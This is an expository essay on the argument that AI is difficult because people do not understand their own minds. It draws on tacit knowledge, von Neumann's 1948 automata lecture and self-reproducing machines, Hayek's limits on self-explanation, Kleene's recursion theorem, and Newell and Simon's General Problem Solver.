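# Self-understanding as a bottleneck for AI research

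## The argument that AI is hard because we do not know our own minds

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as recognise things, use language, plan and solve problems. It became an organised field of research in the 1950s, and for decades progress was slower than its founders had predicted. One explanation starts from the fact that people do many things without knowing how they do them.

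Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot put into words, and the usual example is recognising a face. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that any description we can give of a person will usually fit millions of others, yet we can tell him from all of them at a glance. The British police of Polanyi's day had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but the result still served only as one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about. Fuchs could not have put into words what he knew of the man's appearance.

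Suppose someone could explain how she recognises faces, including which features she attends to, how she compares them with memory, and what she does when the light is bad. A programmer could turn her account into a program that recognises faces. The self-knowledge argument extends this idea to everything else a mind does. It is the claim that AI is hard because we do not know how our own minds work, and would be trivial for a mind that did. Critics reply that partial insight into one's own mind does not make building minds easy, and that people can build capable machines without such insight.

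No single author lays the self-knowledge argument out in full. Assembled from the writers who have stated parts of it, it runs like this:

1. Whatever a mind does, it does by some procedure, and a computer can carry out any procedure that someone describes precisely enough.
2. A mind that fully understood itself could describe its own procedures that precisely.
3. Human beings do not fully understand their own minds.
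4. This lack is the main obstacle to building AI.

Conclusion: AI is hard because human beings do not know their own minds, and it would be trivial for a mind that did.

The idea that a machine needs only a precise description goes back to the document that gave the field its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for funds on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They thought the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but that the larger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". This is close to the fourth premise but not the same, since people can fail to write a program for reasons other than ignorance of themselves. The economist David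 Autor (2022) does connect the difficulty to that ignorance. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, he explains that tasks such as making a compelling argument, or finding a friend's face in a baby photograph, resisted automation because "we don't know 'the rules'" by which we do them. He adds that this was already changing.

### Three claims, and what the difficulty of AI proves

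The argument tends to combine three claims that can be true or false independently. The sufficiency claim is that full self-understanding would be enough to build AI. The necessity claim is that nobody can build AI without some self-understanding. The proportionality claim is that each gain in self-understanding brings a matching gain in AI.

Knowledge can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, and having only part of it may not help. A visitor with a complete map of a hedge maze can walk straight out. But in many mazes she could also reach the exit eventually by keeping one hand on the hedge, without knowing the layout. Half a map may save her no time if the exit is in the other half.

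The difficulty of AI gives the self-knowledge argument only limited support. If full self-understanding would make AI easy, and AI is not easy, then we lack full self-understanding, which hardly anyone doubted. But this does not show that the lack is what makes AI hard. Researchers may have faced some other obstacle, or may not have known of a method that works without full self-understanding. Whether the lack is the *main* obstacle depends on what else was missing, and on what happened when people supplied it.

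Some of the history of AI is evidence against the fourth premise. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is sympathetic to the idea that AI needs a better science of mind. But *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts that deep neural networks (programs that learn from data and are loosely modelled on layers of brain cells) had existed since the 1970s and became successful only around 2010. In between, the web supplied more data, fast parallel chips became available and training methods improved, none of which was a discovery about how people think.

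Even the modest conclusion that we lack full self-understanding depends on the claim that such understanding would be enough to build AI, which some writers doubt. Humphrys (2000), in *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science*, suggests that individual people are not very intelligent, and that most of our intelligence is in our culture, books, machines and other people. If so, a person's perfect account of their own mind would leave out much of what makes them intelligent. Mitchell raises a similar doubt about the body, citing research that ties abstract thought to perception, movement and emotion. A defender can answer that the account should also cover the body and culture. This saves the claim, but it then requires much more than knowledge of one's own mind.

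### What counts as knowing one's own mind

"Self-knowledge" can mean at least three things. Introspection is observing one's own mind from the inside and reporting what one finds. A physical description is a complete record of a system's parts and connections, such as a wiring diagram of a brain. Algorithmic understanding is knowing what procedure the system carries out and why it works, well enough to write it as a program or change it with predictable results. The argument requires full self-understanding, which means having both a complete physical description and algorithmic understanding, and anything less is partial self-insight.

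Introspection is the weakest of these. For example, people locate a sound partly by minute differences in when it reaches each ear, but nobody feels themselves measuring those differences. Researchers learned of this by examining how the brain processes sound. The blog post *thinking is harder than you know* (2008) uses this example and concludes that introspection is probably a poor way to go about building an artificial mind. Polanyi had already allowed for discoveries made from the outside. He noted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, though the performer could not have named them beforehand. The face example therefore establishes only that introspection fails, and leaves open how far study from the outside might get.

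A physical description falls short in a different way, because even a complete list of neuron firings would not explain thought, any more than a list of voltages in a computer would explain the spreadsheet it is running. An online essay, *Is self-ignorance a prerequisite of human-like sentience?*, describes a mind that perceives every firing of its own neurons and sees how each brain state leads to the next. The essay supposes that such a mind would also see how the firings build up into meaning, but that would be an additional ability. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots* (2021), Mitchell said that neuroscientists dream of finding something like the brain's "high-level programming language", a way to make sense of its activity in terms people can follow.

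The word "trivial" is just as ambiguous. It might mean that a mind could easily copy itself. With a machine that could imitate every part faithfully, a physical description could be enough for that, even if nobody understood why the copy worked.

Understanding one's own mind might instead mean being able to design a different or better mind easily, and a description of the mind's parts gives little help with that. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives the analogy of a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The fast cars may just be better specimens of the same design. The same may be true of clever and dull people. A genius who copied herself exactly would have a second genius, but she might have no idea how to design a different kind of mind that surpassed them both.

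"Trivial" might also mean that the program needs little computing power. Mitchell quotes an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". No computer of 1955 came close to that speed. A person with perfect self-understanding at the Dartmouth meeting might have written the program in a summer but had no computer fast enough to run it.

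### Living inside a mind

In *Dreams of AI Design* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that having a mind does not teach people how minds work. He says that nearly all of the mind's work is hidden from introspection, and that people have no inner sensation that anything is missing. Someone predicting what a "contemplative" agent will do imagines being contemplative and notes what she would do, rather than calculating the answer from a model of the agent. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference. It works well enough between people because their brains are similar, but a programmer cannot install it in a machine that has no such brain.

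Yudkowsky gives the comic example of Aristotle, who thought that the brain cooled the blood and that humans were calmer and more contemplative because they had larger brains. An AI designer following this theory would chill the computer. Yudkowsky finds the modern claim that contemplation "emerges" from a great many neurons no better, because it still gives no way to work out what a contemplative thing will do, except by imagining oneself as one.

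A real reduction replaces the mental word with a mechanism whose parts are not mental. Take "evidence". One can say that evidence supports a belief, that it justifies it, that it makes it likelier, and go round in that circle for ever. Bayes's theorem breaks out of it:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here *H* is a hypothesis, *E* is an observation, and *P(H | E)* is the probability of the hypothesis given the observation. To take invented figures, suppose that burglars enter a house on one night in a thousand, and that the alarm sounds on 95% of those nights and 1% of the others. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary is then about 9%. Yudkowsky, who takes the alarm example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning, then adds a small earthquake. If a tremor of that size sets off the alarm half the time when there is no burglar,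 the probability drops to about 0.2%. People revise their belief in the same way without effort and without knowing how, but the calculation involves no feeling of being convinced. Yudkowsky cautions that this is only a first step, because the theorem does not explain where hypotheses come from.

He also uses chess as an example. A designer can say that the program should make good moves, that good moves are those likely to win, and that prudent ones are best, and still have nothing to program. Minimax search is a procedure that can be specified without the word "good". The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on to some depth, and scores every final position. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program, and choosing for itself the move with the best guaranteed score.

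Yudkowsky's essay supports the self-knowledge argument less than it may appear to. He agrees that would-be builders fail because they don't know how intelligence works. But neither of his model reductions is an introspective report, and no human player works through a full tree of moves. In his view, the builder needs an algorithmic understanding of some way to do the job, which may not be the builder's own way. He notes that a plane of a given design would fly just as well if birds had never existed. He also mocked designers who build a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and are shocked when nothing much happens. That part of the essay has dated badly, because the strongest AI systems are now neural networks, and their makers did not first reduce intelligence to a mechanism they understood.

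### Do builders need to know their own minds?

Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, makes the most ambitious version of the necessity claim. He treats AI as a branch of cognitive science, part of the effort to understand ourselves and other animals, and thinks this may make it the hardest thing science will ever attempt. He advised building animal-like machines before attempting human-level intelligence, in the hope of learning what words like "fear", "memory" and "representation" refer to.

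Mitchell makes a more guarded version of the argument. Quanta summarised the 2021 interview by saying that to build a general AI "we may need to know more about our own minds". She said in it that people know a great deal about the world that "we don't even know that we know", such as that a dog on a lead will cross the road with its owner. She thought AI had suffered from losing touch with cognitive science. In her paper of the same year, she says one reason AI keeps turning out harder than people expect is that we are "largely unconscious" of how complex our own thinking is, and she quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that we are least aware of what our minds do best.

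Mitchell's sentence about unconscious complexity explains why AI is harder *than we think*, and so why the forecasts were wrong. Someone who learned how intricate face recognition is would make better predictions but would be no closer to programming it. The stronger point, that not knowing our own minds makes AI itself hard, rests on Mitchell's separate claim that progress will require "a better scientific understanding of intelligence" as it appears across nature, including in human minds.

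Five years later, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell said that the early plan was to program machines to work the way humans do, but that success came from neural networks and learning from data. She was surprised by how far training alone had taken the field, saying "I never would've dreamed it." By then an AI model had settled a famous Paul Erdős geometry problem about distances between points in a plane. Mitchell still wants a science of how these systems work, but she agreed that human intelligence also remains a black box in many ways, as it was throughout this progress.

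The economist Daniel Susskind argued against the necessity claim before most of those results appeared. He was criticising a rule of thumb among labour economists, which he calls the ALM hypothesis after Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who proposed it in 2003. It holds that machines can take over only "routine" tasks, those whose steps people can spell out. The standard examples of tasks machines could not take over were driving in traffic, reading a scrawled cheque and diagnosing disease. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, Susskind (2017) points out that an early type of driverless car appeared two years after the hypothesis was proposed, and that machines later made progress on all three tasks.

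Autor argued that learning machines uncover the rules we follow tacitly, so the tasks had been routine all along. Engineers can also avoid the problem by rearranging the surroundings to suit the machine, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) calls environmental control in its account of Autor's work. Susskind thinks this leaves out the more important possibility, that the machine follows rules unlike ours. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million possible moves a second. A neural network that drew on 129,450 past cases matched dermatologists at judging from a picture whether a patch of skin was cancerous. Susskind concludes that our inability to articulate our own thinking "is no longer a constraint", because the rules a machine could follow far outnumber the rules that people do follow.

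Susskind's two examples weaken the necessity claim in different ways. Deep Blue's engineers understood its procedure, but it was not the one they used themselves. Nobody wrote the diagnostic rules for the skin-cancer network. Susskind concedes in a footnote that such networks are opaque, so it is hard to tell whether one has found a doctor's tacit rules or different ones. This makes little difference to the necessity claim, because the builders did not need self-knowledge in either case. If Autor is right, the machine learned human rules from examples without anyone being able to state them, and if Susskind is right, the rules were never human ones.

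A defender of the self-knowledge argument can still hold the sufficiency claim, which Susskind's reasoning does not address. A mind that fully understood itself might still find AI trivial, and the machines people built by other means are no evidence about what such a mind could do.

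## Von Neumann's 1948 lecture: is describing a mind the same as building one?

The sufficiency claim assumes that a mind could describe itself completely, and that someone could then build a mind from the description. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, by the mathematician John von Neumann, takes up both questions for automata, his word for computing machines and nervous systems. He read the paper at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, seven years before AI had a name. His audience included psychiatrists, anatomists and psychologists. He estimated that the human nervous system had about 10 billion nerve cells and that the computers of the day had some thousands or tens of thousands of elements. He left the workings of a single cell to the physiologists, treated each cell as a "black box" that responds in a known way to known signals, and asked what a great many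 of them could do together.

### From a description to a network

Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, had published a theory of such networks in 1943. Their neuron is much simpler than a real one. At each tick of a clock, it either fires or stays silent. It fires if enough exciting pulses (one or two, depending on its threshold) have just reached it and no inhibiting pulse has. A neuron with two exciting inputs and a threshold of two computes "and", because both inputs must fire. With a threshold of one, it computes "or". With one exciting and one inhibiting input, it computes "this but not that".

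The philosopher Piccinini (2004) recounts how McCulloch and Pitts applied this to an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only an instant. The neuron for feeling heat should fire if the heat receptor has fired, or if the cold receptor fired and then stopped. The second condition is a "this but not that" over two ticks, and an "or" joins it to the first. Anyone who can state this rule in words can draw the network, one connective at a time. McCulloch and Pitts offered their drawing only as a possible mechanism and pointed out that other networks could produce the same illusion.

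Von Neumann concluded that if someone can describe a behaviour "completely and unambiguously" in words, a finite network of these units can carry it out. He called the two "co-extensive", and added that a difficulty of principle can arise only where we also cannot describe the behaviour. This result supports the self-knowledge argument more than any other, because it leaves ignorance as the only obstacle in principle. It even seems to require less than self-understanding, since a complete account of what people do, without how they do it, would be enough.

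The theorem is narrower than this. In their abstract, which The Information Philosopher's *Walter Pitts* reproduces, McCulloch and Pitts claim only that a network exists for logical expressions that meet certain conditions. They also expected that a network on its own could compute less than a Turing machine, the rule-following device with an unlimited paper tape that Alan Turing defined in 1936. Piccinini notes that they stated this without proving it, and that McCulloch later helped spread the mistaken belief that their networks could compute anything a Turing machine can.

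The rule for checking whether the opening and closing brackets in a stream balance takes one sentence to state, but no finite network can apply it to streams of every length. The network has to remember how many brackets are open, and a network of *k* neurons has at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different states. In a long enough run of opening brackets, two different counts must therefore leave it in the same state, and from then on it cannot distinguish them. In 1951 the logician Stephen Kleene worked out which patterns finite networks can recognise, in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, and gave an example of a computable pattern that none of them can. According to *McCulloch and Pitts' neural logical calculus*, he had found McCulloch and Pitts' treatment of networks with loops so obscure that he started afresh.

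Brains are finite too, so this correction weakens the self-knowledge argument only slightly. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott thought finite machines approximated physical ones better than Turing machines did, and doubted that a Turing machine's extra power had much practical use.

The second, more important correction is that a builder cannot always work from a goal alone, so in general a description must also supply a procedure. "Say whether a given program will ever stop" is a clear and complete request, yet Turing proved that no machine can do this for every program, even with unlimited tape. This does not refute the first premise of the self-knowledge argument, which is already about procedures.

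Von Neumann's claim holds for behaviour within fixed limits. He stated it with those limits in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which the philosopher Arthur Burks later edited as part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Suppose a box has several inputs and one output, the start and end times are fixed, and we list the input patterns that should produce an output. Some network will always fit the list, if only by having a separate detector for every pattern. But the list can be enormous. For example, a 10 by 10 grid of black or white squares can show 2<sup>100</sup> different pictures, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

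In the discussion at Pasadena, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch. Von Neumann answered that the description must be short enough to read in a lifetime, and that "this is the place where the real difficulty lies". He guessed that people could write down everything the nervous system outwardly does in 10 or 20 years. But he suspected that a network based on that description would be much larger than the brain, and possibly too large to fit into the physical universe. Building a mind of practical size therefore requires some algorithmic understanding, meaning some knowledge of how the brain produces the same behavior with a much smaller network.

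Nobody at the lecture claimed to have a precise description of the mind. McCulloch envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint, and compared the brain to an "alien, or enemy's, machine". The psychologist Ward Halstead said that his field could describe virtually no class of behaviour with comparable precision. Von Neumann thought engineers were held back by a lack of theory rather than a lack of self-knowledge. He doubted that they could build automata much more complex than those of 1948 without a "very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information". Engineers have since put billions of switches on a single chip. Theory helped, including the circuit design methods that Piccinini traces to McCulloch and Pitts, but the engineers did not need to know how they themselves think.

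### When the shortest description is the thing itself

Von Neumann then qualified his conclusion. We can easily describe how an organism might recognise any figure with three straight sides as a triangle. But people also recognise triangles whose sides are curved or have gaps, and triangles with only shading to mark the interior. Each case is easy to add, but the description grows longer and its limits become less clear. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the ability to see that things are alike. He could not say whether defining visual analogy would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some impractical number. He thought the simplest definition might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

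In the Illinois lectures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann said that about a fifth of the brain deals with vision. On the estimates of the time, that meant a network of some 2 billion relays that only organises a visual picture. He suggested that with ideas as fluid as "visual analogy", we may already have reached the point "where doing a thing is quicker than describing it".

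If von Neumann was right, the rule by which people recognize similarities has no short form. A complete physical description of the mind would exist, but there might be no explanation of its algorithms short enough for a person to follow. Such a mind could still copy itself from its wiring diagram, but it could not predict what a change in the wiring would do.

The evidence for this idea is weaker than von Neumann made it sound. He appealed in 1948 to "some results in modern logic" and in 1949 to a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Burks knew of no such theorem. He considered one candidate, about the length of proofs, but it seemed to support the opposite conclusion, so he wrote to ask Gödel.

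In a reply that Burks printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, Gödel guessed that von Neumann had in mind the theorem that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. That theorem implies that describing what a mechanism does may take more abstract terms than describing its parts, but not that it takes more symbols. Gödel found a better illustration in Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. It has a finite description, but no procedure predicts its behaviour in every case, so a complete account of that behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases. Von Neumann's suggestion about the brain extends this idea to a finite system and remains a conjecture. The skin-cancer network that Susskind cites is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't prove it. The network's connections and weights completely specify how it classifies a picture,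 and nobody wrote a shorter account, though one may exist.

### A machine that contains its own description

Even a long description might seem impossible if the thing it describes has to contain it. A map of everything in a room, if kept in that room, would have to show itself, including the small map drawn on it, and so on without end.

Von Neumann met this problem when he asked how a machine could reproduce. Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has made organisms more complicated. But a machine that builds another needs a complete description of its product and the equipment to read the description and act on it, so it seems that the maker must always be more complicated than what it makes.

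He found the way out in Turing's universal machine. Given a description of another machine on its tape, the universal machine works out step by step what that machine would do, even if the other is far larger. The ability to do this, he said, is no more mysterious than the ability to follow a dictionary and a grammar. Von Neumann imagined a machine that builds things instead of printing symbols. It floats in a reservoir full of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds, and it has these components:

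1. The constructor *A* reads an instruction *I*, a chain of parts that encodes the description of some machine, and builds that machine from the parts around it.
2. The copier *B* duplicates any instruction without interpreting it.
3. The controller *C* makes *A* build the machine that *I* describes, makes *B* copy *I*, inserts the copy into the new machine, and sets the new machine loose.

Call the three together *D*. At this stage *D* has no instruction in it. The designer now writes *I<sub>D</sub>*, the instruction that describes *D*, and inserts it. The result is the machine *E*:

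$$D = A + B + C, \qquad E = D + I_D$$

When *E* runs, *A* builds a new *D*, *B* copies *I<sub>D</sub>*, and *C* puts the copy inside the new *D*. There are now two machines of type *E*, and each can do the same.

Von Neumann insisted that this involves no vicious circle. *D* is complete before anyone writes *I<sub>D</sub>*, and it does not change when *I<sub>D</sub>* is inserted. *I<sub>D</sub>* describes only *D*. *A* follows it as a set of directions, and *B* copies it without interpreting it. Because *B* copies *I<sub>D</sub>*, *I<sub>D</sub>* does not need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another description, and so on without end.

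The instruction can also describe *D* together with some other machine *F*, in which case *E* produces *F* as well as its own offspring. Von Neumann inferred that automata below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he was apparently dissatisfied with the floating parts because they were hard to treat rigorously. In 1952 he began a version in which the machine is a pattern on a grid of cells, but never finished it.

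Von Neumann compared the instruction, *I<sub>D</sub>*, to a gene. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's remark that the genetic code contains only a description of the executive function, not the function itself. Similarly, *I<sub>D</sub>* does nothing until a constructor *A* reads it, and a mind with a perfect blueprint of itself would still need the means to build from it.

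The same method works with words. Consider this instruction: Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it writes the whole instruction again. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`, with a gap, written `%r`, where the quoted text belongs. (The `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` prints as a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with `s` itself and prints the result, which matches the program character for character. The text serves as both the template and the filling, just as *I<sub>D</sub>* serves as both directions and something to copy. *Recursion and Self-reference* (Minea, 2019) shows a longer example from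 a Turing Award lecture, in which the program stores most of its own text as a list and prints the list twice, first as numbers and then as ordinary characters.

Printing is only the simplest thing a program can do with its own text. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, gives an informal statement of a result that Kleene published in 1938: a program can have access to its own code. More exactly, take any program *Q* that needs two inputs, the text of some program and some data *w*. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program *R* for which

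$$R(w) = Q(\text{the text of } R,\; w)$$

*R* does with its own text whatever *Q* would do with that text. If *Q* counts the letters in a program, *R* counts its own letters. If *Q* runs the program it receives, *R* can run a copy of itself. This works even in a programming language with no built-in command for looking up a program's own code, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare.

A University of Delaware page, *Machine Self-Reference*, illustrates the theorem with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its whole mechanism in the mirror, corrects for the reversal and copies it onto the board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot has a complete model of itself without infinite regress. But the page calls this a "low level" self-model. It is a physical description of the robot's parts and connections, and the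 robot may have no idea why they work.

### Hayek and Pugh on minds that explain themselves

Four years after the Pasadena lecture, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that a mind can never fully explain itself. He thought of explanation as a kind of classification, in which the brain models a thing by sorting its elements into classes. He argued that whatever does the sorting must be more complex than the things it sorts. For example, each rod has one length, but a machine that sorts rods by length must be able to respond to many. If an object can have or lack each of *n* properties, the sorter must be able to distinguish 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. It would follow that no brain can explain itself or any other brain as complex, though a more complex brain could explain ours.

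Hayek's conclusion does not follow from this count. A sorter that deals with 30 yes-or-no properties must be able to give more than a billion different responses, but it needs only 30 switches, because 30 switches have more than a billion combined settings. Recording one object takes 30 answers. A system can therefore be described by a record of about its own size, as long as there is somewhere to keep the record.

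Hayek gave a second example, a calculating machine that can show no number above 999,999,999. He pointed out that it can perform far more different sums than that, and concluded that no such machine can work out how many operations it is capable of. If we count only additions of two different whole numbers, the total is 250,000,000,000,000,000. The display can't show all 18 digits at once, but the machine could still give the complete answer by showing nine digits at a time while someone wrote them down.

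He also used a form of the regress, in which a full account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by copying its description instead of describing it again. *D* also stays the same when it receives its description, *I<sub>D</sub>*, which would be hard to achieve inside a head. If memories are changes in the connections between nerve cells, a person who memorised her own wiring would alter it as she learned, so she would do better to write it down, as the robot does.

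A well-known version of the same thought comes from the physicist Emerson Pugh: "If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it ..." O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by Pugh's son, who remembered his father using it around 1938. The blog post *Cognitive Closure* presents it alongside Hayek's argument.

Pugh's remark is persuasive if understanding a brain means having all of it in mind at once. Figures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* show that no one could do that. Von Neumann estimated that a printed page holds about 20,000 binary digits. Identifying one nerve cell among 10 billion takes about 33 digits, so a list with just one connection for each cell would fill more than 16 million pages. Reading it at a page a minute, without sleeping, would take over 30 years. If each cell had a thousand connections, it would take over 30,000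 years. Very small nervous systems are more manageable, and biologists have since mapped a worm's completely.

But people seldom understand complicated things in this way. No engineer has every part of an airliner in mind, yet manufacturers know how their aircraft work, because different people understand different parts and drawings record the rest. Pugh's "we" could be a whole science with its libraries and computers. Hayek allowed that people can have what he called an explanation of the principle, which means knowing how a kind of thing works without being able to predict each instance. Someone may know how ocean waves form and still be unable to predict the shape of the next wave at a given spot. Von Neumann's remarks on visual analogy left open whether the principle of a brain is short enough to grasp, and neither Hayek's counting argument nor Pugh's aphorism settles it.

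### A program that defies its own prediction

One limit on self-knowledge is a matter of logic. Suppose a programmer claims to have written a perfect predictor *P*. Given the text of any program and its input, *P* always announces correctly whether the program will print 0 or 1. A sceptic writes a program *N* that does three things. It obtains its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows. It runs *P* on that text to learn what it is about to print. Then it prints the opposite. If *P* announces 1, *N* prints 0, and if *P* announces 0, *N* prints 1. In symbols,

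$$N(x) = 1 - P(N, x)$$

If *P* were right about *N*, then *P(N, x)* would equal *N(x)*, and both would be one half, which is neither 0 nor 1. So *P* either makes a mistake or never answers. Keller uses the same reversal to prove that no machine can decide, for every program and input, whether the program accepts the input.

*P* cannot succeed by running *N* and watching, because *N* begins by running *P* on *N*. That would start another copy of *N*, which would run *P* again, and neither would ever reach an answer. The endless regress that Hayek feared therefore occurs in prediction, although self-description avoids it.

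A person can behave like *N*. If you tell a contrary child which hand she is about to raise, she raises the other. An observer who kept the forecast secret might be right every time, and a more cooperative child might make an announced forecast come true. The proof rules out only a predictor that is right about every program, including programs that consult it first. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann drew on Turing's related result to say that you can build an organ that does anything an automaton can do, but "you cannot build an organ which tells you whether it can be done".

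Building does not require this kind of foresight. The constructor *A* reads each item in the instruction and adds the next part, without working out how the finished machine will behave. Even Hayek accepted in his book that people who knew the principle of the brain might build a machine that fully reproduced its action, and that the machine might predict what a brain would do. He compared it to a calculating machine, whose builders know the rules it follows but not the answers it will give. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, instead attributes to him the view that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind.

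A mind could therefore have a complete description of itself, and build another mind from it, without being able to predict everything that either of them would do. To improve the design, it would need to predict the effects of at least some changes, and the description alone is not enough for that. An AI system with access to its own weights would be in the same position.

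## The General Problem Solver: programming what people say while they think

Von Neumann left open where a usable description of thinking would come from. One obvious source is the person doing the thinking. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology recorded people talking their way through logic problems. They then wrote a program meant to solve the same problems by the same steps. They named it the General Problem Solver, or GPS, and Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*.

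The three had already written a program that proved theorems in logic. They now wanted one that reached its answers the way a person does, so they asked people to say whatever came to mind while solving problems. Psychologists call the transcript a thinking-aloud protocol. It is a modest form of introspection, because the speaker only voices thoughts and leaves the researcher to explain them.

### Means–ends analysis

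People in these sessions kept mentioning what they had, what they wanted and what stood in the way. Newell and Simon called this way of working means-ends analysis, and illustrated it with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his present situation and his goal is distance. A car changes distance, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries. His problem is now telling the shop he needs one, which he can do by telephone.

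GPS follows the same pattern with three kinds of goal. To *transform* one expression into another, it compares the two and picks out a difference. To *reduce* that difference, it chooses an operator (a permitted move) from a table that lists which operators affect which differences. To *apply* the operator, it checks whether the operator fits the expression. If it does, GPS carries out the move and compares again. If not, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the expression until the operator fits, and that subgoal can lead to others. To avoid going round in circles, GPS rejects any subgoal that is no easier than the goal it is meant to serve.

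In one small problem that GPS solved, the starting expression is "R and (if not P, then Q)" and the goal is "(Q or P) and R". The letters can stand for any statements.

1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds that R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The table links differences of position to a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". The rule fits, and gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
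2. GPS compares again. R is now in place, but the other part has an "if … then" where the goal has an "or".
3. The table offers several rules that change one connecting word into another. The first that GPS tries converts between "or" and "and", so it doesn't fit an "if … then". GPS would first have to get rid of the "if … then", which is the difficulty it started with, so it rejects this subgoal.
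4. It tries another rule, which rewrites "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". Here A is "not P", and the two negatives cancel. The result is "(P or Q) and R".
5. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. The swapping rule gives "(Q or P) and R", which matches the goal.

A program that tried every permitted move in every order would also find this answer, but would waste most of its computation. GPS considers only moves relevant to a difference it has detected. Its makers knew why this works and could predict what would happen if they altered the table. They therefore had an algorithmic understanding of the method, which they got partly by listening to people think aloud.

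### The program and the student

In 1961, Newell and Simon published a comparison of a trace of the program's goals with the words of an engineering student. The student had twelve rules for rewriting strings of symbols but did not know they were rules of logic. His task was to turn "(if R, then not P) and (if not R, then Q)" into "not (not Q and P)".

The student first considered a rule that keeps one half of an "and" expression and drops the other. He gave it up because he would lose either P or Q, and he needed both. Next he thought of a rule for pulling out a term that the two halves share. That rule needs an "or" in each half, so he looked for a way to remove the "if … then" signs. GPS evaluated the same rule for dropping half the expression and rejected it for much the same reason. It then turned to the rule for shared terms and set the subgoal of removing the "if … then" signs.

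The student changed both halves of the expression at once, whereas GPS changed one and then the other. His change produced "(not R or not P) and (R or Q)", where the halves no longer share a term because one contains "not R" and the other "R". He then said that he should have changed only the left half. GPS could abandon an approach, but it could not review a completed step and work out what it should have done instead.

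The match is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Newell and Simon had developed the program using similar recordings, so some resemblance was to be expected. They also had to decide which goal each of the student's remarks expressed, which took skill. Waterman and Newell (1971) later tried to automate this work in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*. Their program took a person's words as input and produced a description of how that person's knowledge of the problem changed.

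The recording also had gaps. The student said that he wanted to get rid of a sign, but he didn't say how he had spotted it or how one rule out of twelve came to mind. GPS needed code for both, so Newell, Shaw and Simon had to write it without any report from the student to copy.

### Where the program stopped being useful

GPS was general because its method did not depend on the subject matter. By 1969 Newell and his former student George Ernst had applied a later version to eleven kinds of task, including simple integrals and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs. For each task, somebody first had to specify the objects, the operators and the differences, and say which differences were hardest to remove. Much of the intelligence in solving a real problem goes into this preparation. A person who wants to settle a family quarrel, for example, has no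 list of permitted moves and may not know what a settlement would look like.

The size of the search was another obstacle. Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver* notes that the program can "in principle" solve any problem in a suitable logical form, but the number of possible paths soon becomes unmanageable. If a solution takes ten steps and ten moves are available at each step, there are 10 billion sequences to try. If means–ends analysis narrows the choice to two moves a step, only about a thousand remain. But if the solution takes forty steps, two moves a step still give about a trillion sequences.

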